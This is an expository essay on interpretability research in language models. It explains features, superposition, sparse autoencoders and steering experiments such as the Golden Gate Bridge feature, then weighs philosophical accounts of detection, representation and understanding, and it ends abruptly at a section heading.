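# Concept Detectors and Conceptual Grasp in Neural Networks

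## What features are and what is in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers set by training rather than by hand, so researchers have to work out what those numbers do. One branch of that research, mechanistic interpretability, looks for *features*, which are directions (or other structures) in a network's activations that correspond to some property of the input or output text. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations nearly all occur on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

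The model seems at least to contain a *detector* for that bridge, meaning an internal state that reliably becomes active when something is present and seldom otherwise. This may not mean that the model understands what the bridge is, since a smoke alarm is also a detector and nobody thinks it understands fire. Conceptual grasp means understanding a concept rather than just responding to its instances, and people disagree about how much must be added to a detector to produce it. Some of that disagreement is about how networks work, but much of it is about what the word "understand" means.

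### From predicting text to directions

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Training then slightly adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually followed more probable. This procedure contains no explicit rule about bridges. But texts about the Golden Gate Bridge continue differently from texts about the Brooklyn Bridge, so a network with an internal state that distinguishes them will predict better than one without it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, conclude that a model will tend to learn distinctions that help prediction and will never learn those that never help.

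Between input and output the text passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, and for each token, the state of the network is a list of numbers, its activations. A list of D numbers is a vector, a point in a space of D dimensions, which is where the talk of directions comes from. Take a direction w of length 1 in that space and an activation vector x. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the projection of x onto w, a measure of how far x lies along w. If the projection is large whenever the text concerns furry animals and near zero otherwise, w is a candidate for a furriness feature. On this picture the whole activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of such directions,

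x ≈ f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_K w_K

where f_i is the activation of feature i, and for any given input most of the f_i are zero.

The size of f_i may mean different things for different kinds of feature. For a gradable property such as loudness, it may track how loud the described scene is. Entities such as the Golden Gate Bridge do not come in degrees, so for them Beckmann and Queloz read the size as an internal strength, roughly how salient the input makes the bridge for predicting what comes next.

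The *linear representation hypothesis* is that concepts correspond to directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), separates a strong version, that directions are the best description for every concept, from a weak version, that they work for some. The weak version has decent support, but there are several counterexamples to the strong one. The survey calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

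*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for something in the network and for something in the world. In the case of a Golden Gate Bridge feature, philosophers would call the direction in the network the vehicle and the bridge the content. Here "feature" always means the direction. Calling a direction "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" makes it easy to forget that what it represents, if anything, is still an open question.

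### Superposition

Researchers tried the simpler approach of studying neurons one by one, but found that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are *polysemantic*. The leading explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

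A space of D dimensions can hold only D directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored along nearly perpendicular directions interfere with one another. Two directions 80 degrees apart have a cosine of about 0.17, so a feature active at strength 10 along one also produces a value of 1.7 along the other. This interference does little harm if few features are active at once and the network filters out small values.

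In the smallest case, two features share one dimension. Feature A is stored as a positive number and feature B as a negative one, so that x = f_A − f_B. A *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, recovers A when applied to x and B when applied to −x. This fails only when both features are active together and partly cancel, which hardly ever happens if both are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that as two features in one dimension become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

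Superposition works in theory and in small networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which made the idea prominent, demonstrated it in simple ReLU networks but left open what carries over to real ones. Barez and colleagues still list superposition as a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can also become polysemantic for other reasons.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features overlap in this way, somebody has to unmix them. The standard tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), an auxiliary network that researchers train on recorded activations while the language model itself stays frozen. Two teams published the method for language models within weeks of each other in 2023, Bricken and colleagues in one case and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) in the other. For an activation vector x of D numbers and a dictionary of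 K features, with K much larger than D, the basic version is

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x' = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖x − x'‖² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_K)

The first line is the encoder, which turns x into K non-negative feature activations. The second is the decoder, which approximates x as a weighted sum of the feature directions w_i from before, now the columns of the matrix W_d. The terms b_e and b_d are constant offsets. Training minimises the loss, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, with λ setting their relative weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could simply copy x into its larger middle layer, and the result would be uninformative. Ideally the penalty would count the active features, but a count provides no useful gradient for training, so the loss uses the sum of the activations instead.

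With that substitution, the autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing anything else by making every f_i tiny and every column of W_d correspondingly long. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) prevent this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* by multiplying each f_i in the penalty by the length of its column. Other versions fix the columns at length 1.

Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. A few months later, Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features may leave as much as a third of it unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were dead, meaning they were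 never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

The loss has no term for meaning or for what the language model later does with x. Bricken and colleagues consider the second omission an advantage, because a feature's downstream effects can then serve as an independent check. It also means that a low loss doesn't prove that the SAE has found the components the network itself uses. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs with the same design and data but different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, though the frequent and semantically clear ones tend to recur. Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They remain agnostic, but take some encouragement from finding similar features in different models.

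### Labels and interventions

An SAE produces numbered directions without names. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest of the three dictionaries. To name a feature, researchers run a lot of text through the model, rank the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and read the top ones. Templeton and colleagues print examples from the top 20. They also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, use a rubric to rate roughly 1,000 activations per feature by how well the text matched the proposed label.

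A label is thus a generalisation from examples, with most weight given to those that activate the feature most strongly. Weaker activations fit the label less closely, and those of the bridge feature include similar bridges and other tourist attractions. A feature can also stay off where its label applies. Barez and colleagues describe *absorption*, in which a feature for words that start with S stays off at the word "short" because a narrower feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction. Even a good label summarises only what switches the feature on, and Shi and colleagues stress that a feature which words describe well need not be one that the network uses.

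To find out whether the network uses it, researchers intervene. They can do this more easily than neuroscientists can because, as Anthropic notes in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, they can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input. Three interventions are common. Each alters x at some layer while the model is processing a text and lets the remaining layers run as usual.

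*Steering* raises or lowers a feature's activation. To set feature i to a chosen value c, one replaces x with x + (c − f_i) w_i and observes what the model then writes. *Ablation* removes the feature by setting c = 0, so x becomes x − f_i w_i. Both leave the rest of x unchanged, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. *Swapping*, usually called activation patching in the literature, copies a feature's activation from one input into the model's run on another. For example, one records the activation on "The best-known bridge in San Francisco is the" and writes it into the run on "The best-known bridge in Brooklyn is the". If the model now completes the Brooklyn sentence with "Golden Gate", the feature carries at least part of the difference between the two inputs.

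Successful steering shows that a feature can drive the output, and successful ablation shows that the output depended on it. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that are causally relevant in this way as well as predictive. They caution that a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests may not be the only place where the model encodes refusal, and may capture only part of how it does so.

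### What would count as understanding

Even when a feature passes all of these tests, two people can agree on the results and still disagree about whether the model understands anything. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for sorting out such disputes. The first step is to specify S and T in the claim "S understands T". S might be language models in general or one trained model. T might be a steel structure in California, the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge", or how suspension bridges stay up, and a system could do well on one of these and badly on another.

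Their central example compares two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of real measurements of the distance fallen after one second, two seconds, and so on. EQUATION computes d = ½ g t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP is correct for 83% of inputs and EQUATION for only 76%, because the formula ignores the air friction that affected the measurements. Asked which system understands falling objects better, an imaginary Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP, because Dr Benchmark considers performance at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode treats a test score as only indirect evidence of understanding, and picks EQUATION because it contains the relationship between distance and time, which the table holds implicitly at best.

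Neither Dr Decode nor Dr Benchmark has made a mistake about the facts. Dr Decode holds a *model-based* account, on which understanding is a matter of a system's internal properties, including its representations and algorithms. Dr Benchmark holds an *ability-based* account, on which understanding is a matter of what the system can do. Dr Benchmark therefore thinks the score *constitutes* understanding, in whole or in part, while Dr Decode thinks the same score is only *evidence* of it.

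An ability-based account does not have to agree with the 83%. For a time that is not in the table, such as 1.5 seconds, EQUATION returns about 11 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. If the ability that matters is handling new cases, performance alone is enough to favour EQUATION.

Both accounts have a known weakness. On the model-based account, a system might have the right internal representations but not use them. One would hesitate to say that a person understands Newton's law of gravitation if her brain encodes it but she keeps misapplying it. This is why interventions matter so much in arguments from features to understanding. The ability-based account requires inferring a general ability from a finite set of answers, and models that top the common benchmarks often perform poorly when the test data change slightly. Chen and colleagues also describe two requirements that one could add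 to either account: a suitable causal history (the system's states must trace back to actual bridges) and subjective experience. Evidence about features doesn't bear directly on either requirement.

On a model-based account, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is a candidate for a small part of understanding the bridge. On an ability-based account, it is at most evidence of how the model will handle new questions. The difficulty for both accounts is that we would expect even a look-up table to contain features that detect their objects and control the output. To return the right row for "2 seconds", LOOK-UP needs a component that responds only to "2 seconds". This component is a perfectly specific detector, and it has a causal effect on the output, since tampering with it produces the wrong row. Whatever sets EQUATION apart must therefore lie in how the detected item connects with everything else.

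There are three proposals for what those connections should be. The first is inferential connections, which let someone who grasps the concept draw the right conclusions from it, for instance that a person standing in the middle of the Golden Gate Bridge is above water. The second is counterfactual sensitivity, the ability to track what would and would not change if the facts were different. For example, a Golden Gate Bridge painted grey would look different but still cross the strait. The third is use in new combinations, the ability to combine the concept with others in thoughts one has never had before.

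The *statistical-pattern charge* against any claim of grasp is that language models only reproduce regularities in their training text and understand nothing. Beckmann and Queloz reject this charge. They compare its view of language models to a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which passes for intelligent by consulting an enormous memorised table of inputs and outputs.

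## What feature studies show about detection and control

Even LOOK-UP contains perfect detectors, so we can't tell whether a language model understands anything just by finding a detector in it. But every stronger claim about a feature assumes that the feature at least detects what its label describes, and this has been harder to establish than the first striking examples suggested.

### Sensitivity, specificity and rare concepts

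A detector can fail by staying inactive when the concept is present or by activating when it is absent. *Sensitivity* is the proportion of cases with the concept in which the feature is active. *Specificity* is the proportion of cases without the concept in which the feature is inactive, and the false-positive rate is 100% minus specificity. Because activations vary in strength, both measures depend on the threshold for counting a feature as active. Raising the threshold increases specificity but lowers sensitivity.

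If a concept is rare, a detector can catch most cases, have a low false-positive rate, and still be wrong nearly every time it activates. Suppose a concept occurs in 100 of every million tokens and a feature catches 95 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the feature also activates on about 10,000 other tokens, so under 1% of its activations are correct. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it activates on only about 10 other tokens, so about 90% of its activations are correct.

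Statisticians call the share of correct activations *precision*. It depends on how common the concept is as well as on the detector. If the concept occurred only once in a million tokens, less than 9% of the second feature's activations would be correct. References to one particular bridge are surely rare in ordinary text, so a feature for that bridge needs an extremely low false-positive rate to have high precision.

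### Testing the Golden Gate Bridge feature

The landmark study is still Templeton and colleagues' test of whether a method that had worked on a one-layer transformer would also work on a commercial model. They used Claude 3 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's medium-sized model when it was released in March 2024 and is now several generations old. They trained three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. The larger dictionaries wasted more of their capacity, as the share of dead features rose from 2% to 35% to 65%.

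The team aimed to show that a feature's concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that intervening on the feature has relevant effects on behavior. They call the first property specificity, though in the terms above it is precision. To measure it, they had Claude 3 Opus score passages on a rubric from 0, for a label irrelevant to the whole passage, to 3, for a label that cleanly identifies the activating text. They tested four features chosen for their straightforward interpretations: the bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For all four, strongly activating passages scored as highly consistent with the label.

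The weaker activations fit the label less well, and Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons. A feature's strength might reflect the model's confidence, or the feature might respond weakly to related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks. The autoencoder might have separated the features imperfectly. Features that aren't quite perpendicular might interfere with one another inside the model. The label might also be slightly wrong. A weak response to another landmark would be a mistake under some of these explanations and correct behavior under others. The team don't decide between them, though they doubt that very weak activations mean much. Rounding those down to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse.

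The team tested sensitivity much less. Measuring it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the bridge, collected without using the feature, and they found no rigorous way to produce such samples at scale. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In every example they show, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

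The feature probably doesn't just respond to a string of letters, since it responds to the Korean sentence and the photograph, which share no letters with the English name. But the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is about as easy as a case can be. Beckmann and Queloz mention that the feature also responds to "the colored bridge in SF", which is harder, but we can't tell from a few successes how many passing references it misses.

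The same study's tests on computer code are in some ways more impressive, because they compare rival labels for a feature. One feature was active on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in a Python program. It stayed off when the same misspelling appeared in an English sentence, so it doesn't respond to typos in general. It also came on for similar bugs in C and Scheme and for division by zero, so it isn't limited to Python or to misspellings. The label "errors in code" fits all of these results. The researchers say they haven't shown that the feature covers every kind of error, and they suspect that many other features also help detect errors.

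Another feature was active on the names of functions that add numbers. It responded to a function called "bar" when the code defined it as addition, but not when the code defined it as multiplication. It also responded when "bar" did no addition itself but called another function that did. This requires the model to carry information from one definition to another, which matching words against a list could not do.

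Features also compare well with the model's own neurons. For 82% of a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found no neuron in any earlier layer with a correlation above 0.3, so the autoencoder wasn't just reproducing neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared the two more systematically in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. For each of four parts of speech, they took the 80 units that were most active on average. The four sets had around 38% of their units in common when the units were the base model's neurons, and 18% when they were features of an SAE with about 16,000 features.

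They also scored how well a unit's range of activations for one concept is separated from its range for others, from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). On a dataset with 14 topics, the neurons of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, averaged 0.405. The features averaged 0.621, and those of an SAE four times as large averaged 0.680. Features are clearly better detectors than neurons, but many still respond to several concepts.

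### Where features and labels come apart

Probes are harder for SAE features to beat than neurons are. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect a concept from the model's activations. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) summarises two large comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and on SAE features computed from them. The features added no predictive power, even when data were scarce or labels were noisy. Wu and colleagues tested detection of 500 concepts in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, and four simpler methods beat the SAE. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAEs lower priority.

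Peng and colleagues reply that these tests start from a concept somebody has already named, whereas an SAE is most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. They also point out that a reconstruction contains less information than the original, so a disadvantage at detection is expected. I think this is a good defence of SAEs as research tools, but in making it they concede that SAEs are at a disadvantage in detection.

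The model contains information about basketball players, but the feature with the matching label is often not the best place to read it.

One reason is absorption, where a feature for words starting with S stays off at "short". The training loss favours this. Suppose the activation vector at "short" is 3 units along the starts-with-S direction plus 4 units along a perpendicular direction for the word itself. Two separate features reconstruct this exactly, with a penalty proportional to 3 + 4 = 7. A single feature pointing along the combined direction does so with a penalty proportional to √(3² + 4²) = 5. Leaving the general feature off therefore lowers the penalty, and the general feature ends up with gaps in its coverage that depend on which narrower features exist.

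*Splitting* also reduces sensitivity. Where a small dictionary has one broad feature, a larger dictionary has several narrow ones that together cover roughly the same cases with little overlap. If a concept splits into ten equally common parts, each of the ten features can have perfect precision and still detect only 10% of the cases. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) observed something similar with broad concepts such as positive sentiment. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept needed at least ten features before adding more made little difference.

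*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) cites Matryoshka SAEs as a remedy for absorption. These train nested dictionaries together, so that the small inner ones have to reconstruct the activations without the narrower features outside them. One could also treat a group of features, rather than a single feature, as the detector. This loses some of the original appeal, which was that one could point to a direction and say what it stood for.

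The features may also reflect the autoencoder as much as the model. Costa and Tolooshams credit several teams, including Paulo and Belrose, with showing that repeated training runs produce different dictionaries. Barez and colleagues likewise report low overlap between runs. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each autoencoder design makes assumptions about the shape of concepts and misses concepts that don't fit them, so switching designs can reveal some concepts and hide others. They propose a new design that allows for concepts of different dimensions and for concepts that no flat boundary can separate from the rest.

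Two dictionaries can differ without either being wrong. For the same passage, one might use a feature for bridges and a feature for San Francisco, while another uses a single feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and both might reconstruct the model's activations equally well. A Golden Gate Bridge feature in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model has a separate component for the bridge. The evidence would be stronger if the feature also appeared in dictionaries trained with different seeds and designs.

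Heap and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs may produce seemingly interpretable features even from transformers with random weights, as Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026) note in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. Such a network has learned nothing, but different words still enter it as different vectors, and text is full of regularities, so an autoencoder can find directions that go with particular words or topics. Coherent top examples, and the labels based on them, are therefore not enough to show that a model has concepts.

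Heap and colleagues' result undermines some kinds of evidence more than others. There is no reason to expect a network with random weights to map the Greek and Korean names of a bridge to the same direction, or to connect a function with another function that it calls. There is also no reason to expect that pushing on a direction in an untrained network would make it write about the matching topic. The result is a good argument for running the same tests on a random network as a control, and for giving little weight to any test that the random network passes.

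Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. Costa and Tolooshams mention the days of the week, which models can arrange in a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, their projections onto a feature pointing at Wednesday are 1 for Wednesday, about 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and negative for the other four days. With a threshold of 0.7, this feature detects only Wednesday, but with a threshold of 0.5 it also responds to Tuesday and Thursday. Seven such features could detect every day, but only their arrangement represents the weekly cycle, in which Monday follows Sunday.

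*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), by Bhalla and colleagues, addresses this problem in general. A manifold is a curved line or surface of this kind. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, concepts lie on low-dimensional shapes, which SAEs can capture both globally and locally. So SAEs can still work when these shapes are curved, but the curvature is one more reason to doubt that a single feature with a single label is the right unit.

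### What steering adds

A feature can reliably track a concept without affecting what the model says about it. To test whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature affected Claude's output, Templeton and colleagues clamped it at ten times its normal maximum, whatever the input. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally replied that it had none. With the feature clamped, it said "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange color, towers and cables. For a while, Anthropic let the public talk to a version steered this way, called Golden Gate Claude, which kept bringing conversations back to the bridge.

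The team had chosen the label by reading texts in which the feature was active. They then intervened in conversations where it was inactive, and the effect still matched the label. This would be unlikely if the direction were idle or badly mislabelled. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature is a causal lever that the system actively exploits in producing its output. The experiment strongly supports the claim that the feature is a causal lever. It is weak evidence that the system actively exploits it, because that claim is about what the model does without intervention, and the experiment set the feature to ten times its maximum.

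Clamping a feature far above its normal peak gives the later layers a vector unlike any that ordinary text produces, and they may process it quite differently from a normal one. Superposition makes this worse. If two feature directions are 80 degrees apart, as in the earlier example, one feature at a normal peak of 10 causes interference of only 1.7 in the other. Clamped at 100, it causes 17, which is more than the other feature's own peak if that is also 10. The clamp may therefore turn on many other features.

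Steering the Golden Gate Bridge feature also produces behavior that the feature doesn't normally cause. Articles about the bridge activate the feature strongly, but the model doesn't respond to them by describing itself as the bridge.

Some other interventions in the study were a little weaker. Setting the code error feature to three times its maximum made the model invent an error message for a correct program. Setting it to minus five times its maximum made the model give the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault, although a feature that has passed through a ReLU is never negative in normal use. With the addition feature at five times its maximum, the model answered 3 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and explained that the function returns a sum. Templeton and colleagues also estimated how much each feature contributed when the model ran ordinary code containing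 an addition function, and this feature was among the top ten. That estimate is better evidence about the model's normal operation than the intervention that made it claim to be a bridge.

### Removing features at their normal strength

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) ablate features instead of amplifying them, which avoids extreme settings. They choose which features to test from the weights, without running any text through the model. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens shows which tokens the feature promotes.

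Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens are spelled similarly, the model's own vectors for those tokens are similar, and the feature's influence is concentrated on few tokens. By this measure, about 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B are semantic, with fewer in the middle layers than at either end. These percentages should be read cautiously because they depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose, at the median of one reference layer. The measure would also probably exclude a feature for something like sarcasm, which has no vocabulary of its own, however meaningful the feature was.

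The removal test is more informative. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, it removed 100 semantic features per layer, each on the prompt that activated it most. For comparison, it also removed a non-semantic feature of matched size at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect on its predicted token in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change in the token's score was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic features. These effects are substantial, since a change of 1 multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7, and they occur at feature strengths the model reaches on its own.

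Many features also influence *attention*, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier tokens while processing a later one. Some affect which earlier tokens a position attends to, and others affect how much attention a position receives from later ones. Removing a feature of the first kind changed the relevant attention pattern by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a matched feature did. A label based on a feature's top examples would not capture these effects on attention.

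A feature can therefore detect one thing and control another. Liu and Deng found that in Llama, features in early layers mostly match input tokens, while those in late layers mostly match output tokens. Mueller and colleagues cite a finding by Arad and colleagues that the features that detect a concept in the input are distinct from those that control it in the output. The bridge feature both detected and controlled its concept, but we can't assume that other features do. For example, changing a feature that detects deception well may not make the model more or less deceptive.

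### Features that look separate

A feature that controls the right concept may also control several others. To measure this, Mueller and colleagues generated about 383,000 sentences from a grammar that let them set each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations these sentences produced in Pythia-70M, a very small model, and Gemma-2-2B. Most features correlated with only one property, which is a good result by the usual measures. One would expect steering such a feature to change only that property.

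They then set the best feature for each property to five times its maximum and used probes on the final layer to measure the changes. Their *selectivity* score divides the change in the intended property by the sum of the changes in all the unrelated ones. With nearly uncorrelated training data, the average score was between 0.25 and 0.33. At a score of 0.3, the side effects on the seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" or "fantasy", add up to more than three times the intended effect. The average side effect is therefore a bit under half the size of the intended one. A few features did much better, with top scores around 1.

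Strangely, the features hardly interact. When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00. Suppose feature A raises positive sentiment by 2 and science by 1, while feature B raises sentiment by 0.5 and science by 3. If steering with both raises sentiment by 2.5 and science by 4, neither feature alters what the other does. But steering with A still changes science as well as sentiment. Two features can therefore occupy different parts of the activation space and still affect the same concepts.

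The sentences were artificial and covered only four properties, and five times the maximum is again an abnormal setting, so spillover might typically be smaller in normal use. Some spillover might even be appropriate. Raising the Golden Gate Bridge feature ought to make San Francisco a more likely topic, because the two are connected, but it is harder to see why changing the subject area should affect a verb's tense.

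Fereidouni and colleagues got results compatible with this when they tried to erase concepts from a model. Their method weakens a unit only to the extent that its current activation is typical of the target concept. It worked better on SAE features than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they silenced the relevant units completely, features did better in only 19 of 40. The advantage of features seems to depend on treating each one as partly shared between concepts, rather than as belonging to a single concept.

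### Detection, separation and approximation

Zhang and colleagues grade how well features match a concept. They treat a concept C as a set of points in activation space and compare it with the region θ in which a feature, or a group of features, is active. *Detection* requires only that θ cover C. *Separation* requires that θ also exclude everything outside C in the observed data. *Approximation* requires that θ fit C closely everywhere, including in parts of the space with no data yet.

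Detection in this sense requires only perfect sensitivity. A feature that is always on would qualify, so this standard is much weaker than what people ordinarily expect of a detector. Separation also requires perfect specificity on the data at hand. Approximation requires both on unobserved cases as well.

Single features often fall short because a ReLU feature divides the space with a flat boundary. It can separate a concept only if the whole concept can lie on one side of such a boundary and everything else on the other, which is impossible when other concepts surround it. Requiring several features to be active at once works better because several flat boundaries can enclose a region. That region is always convex, meaning it has no dents, so a group of features can approximate a concept arbitrarily closely only if the concept is also convex.

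Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points in two dimensions. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and equals 1 only when both are perfect. For a concept that no single feature could separate, the score rose from 0.41 with one feature to 0.85 with four. Another concept, which one feature separated perfectly, scored only 0.93 when the test included regions without data. The three grades carry over to language models, but the numbers from these toy experiments don't.

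The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strong activations fall almost entirely on references to the bridge, so the region of strong activation lies almost entirely inside the concept. Detection in Zhang and colleagues' sense requires the reverse, that the concept lie inside the region. The evidence for this is encouraging but thin, consisting of some encyclopedia sentences, a few descriptions and some pictures. Separation requires both, and the study comes close to showing the first.

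The pictures are also slight evidence for approximation, since they differ from anything in the autoencoder's training data. A proper test would need many near misses, such as a scale model of the bridge, a film in which somebody destroys it, or a red suspension bridge in Lisbon. The bridge feature is also a favorable case, because the researchers picked it for its clarity. A feature picked at random may not even cover all instances of its concept, because absorption leaves gaps that a list of top examples can't reveal.

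## How a detector differs from a representation and a concept

If further work showed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active at every reference to the bridge and at nothing else, it would be a perfect detector, but we still wouldn't know whether it is anything more. Philosophers discussed this distinction long before language models existed, usually using animals and household devices as examples.

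### Parrots, thermostats and pigeons

Wilfrid Sellars, and later Robert Brandom, asked what separates a person who reports that something is red from a parrot that has learned to say "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be just as accurate, but the person can also say that the thing is colored and not green, and she will take the report back if she finds out that the room has red lighting. The parrot can't draw conclusions from its "red" or treat anything as evidence against it. Brandom concludes that the parrot only has a reliable way of responding, while the person has a concept, because her report can serve as a reason for other claims and can itself need reasons.

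A thermostat also responds reliably, since it turns on the heating whenever the room gets too cold. Brandom uses iron to show how little this requires. Iron rusts in wet surroundings but not in dry ones, and in that sense it sorts its surroundings into wet and dry. If responding reliably were enough for having a concept, iron would have the concept of wetness.

Pigeons are harder to dismiss. In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland rewarded pigeons for pecking when a slide had a person in it, and the birds then sorted slides they had never seen. Herrnstein and colleagues later got similar results with trees, bodies of water and one particular woman. A tree did not have to be green, leafy or upright for the pigeons to peck at it, and some of the treeless slides had green or branching things in them, so no single visible property explains the sorting. In 1995 Shigeru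 Watanabe and colleagues taught pigeons to tell Monet's paintings from Picasso's. The birds could also sort unfamiliar paintings by both artists, and they treated Cézanne and Renoir like Monet, and Braque and Matisse like Picasso.

Pigeons can also memorise hundreds of slides when no rule connects the rewarded ones, but a look-up table of memorised pictures can't explain their correct responses to new ones. The birds that recognised one woman across many photographs did something similar to what the bridge feature does when it responds to both a Korean sentence and a photograph.

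The experiments don't show whether the pigeons had the concept of a particular woman, or of a tree, because a pigeon in the apparatus could only peck or not peck. A pigeon that sorts slides of trees may also expect trees to have branches to land on, but testing this would require a task in which it could use the classification for something other than getting grain. A study that records only which texts activate a feature has the same limitation.

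### Three conditions on representation

Representing a property requires more than detecting it but less than having a concept of it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

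Information is the easiest condition to meet. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, spells it out as mutual information. For an internal state R and a property z,

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

where H(z) is the average surprise at finding out whether z is present, and H(z | R) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows R. Take the two imaginary features from before, each of which catches 95 of the 100 tokens per million that involve some rare concept. The one with about 10 false alarms removes roughly 90% of the uncertainty about whether the concept is present. The one with about 10,000 false alarms is wrong 99 times out of 100 when it activates, but it still removes about 41%, because it narrows the search from a million tokens to ten thousand. Yetman only requires a figure above zero, so almost anything passes, including the nail.

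Use is more demanding. Yetman imagines having a map of Toronto that is good only for soaking up spilled milk. What the map shows about the streets makes no difference to how it soaks up the milk. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe how to test for use, with grammatical number as the example. After "I ate these", a language model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple". Suppose researchers find a direction that seems to mark "these" as plural. If they change the marking to singular and "apple" becomes the more likely word, they have causal evidence that the model uses that direction to keep track of number. The steering experiments on the bridge feature provide the same kind of evidence, though the extreme setting weakens it.

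How a state is used also helps determine what it represents. The Toronto map carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but its owner does nothing that depends on ink, so the map doesn't represent ink supplies. Similarly, the bridge feature must carry information about fog and tourism, since texts about the bridge often mention them. On Yetman's account, the feature represents the bridge if it has a causal role in how the model deals with the bridge, and if the model would still deal with the bridge in much the same way under slightly different circumstances. Harding ties representation to a particular task, such as answering one type of question. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other. A feature that mattered for only one form of prompt would be closer to a memorised answer.

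These conditions don't guarantee that a representation is about anything interesting. Yetman considers an imaginary translation program that stores pairs of neighbouring letters alongside French words. Given the unfamiliar word "kitty", the program finds that most of its letter pairs match those of "kitten" and answers *chaton*. Yetman counts the stored letter patterns as learned representations. This seems right, but they represent spelling, and nothing in the program represents kittens.

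### When an activation is a mistake

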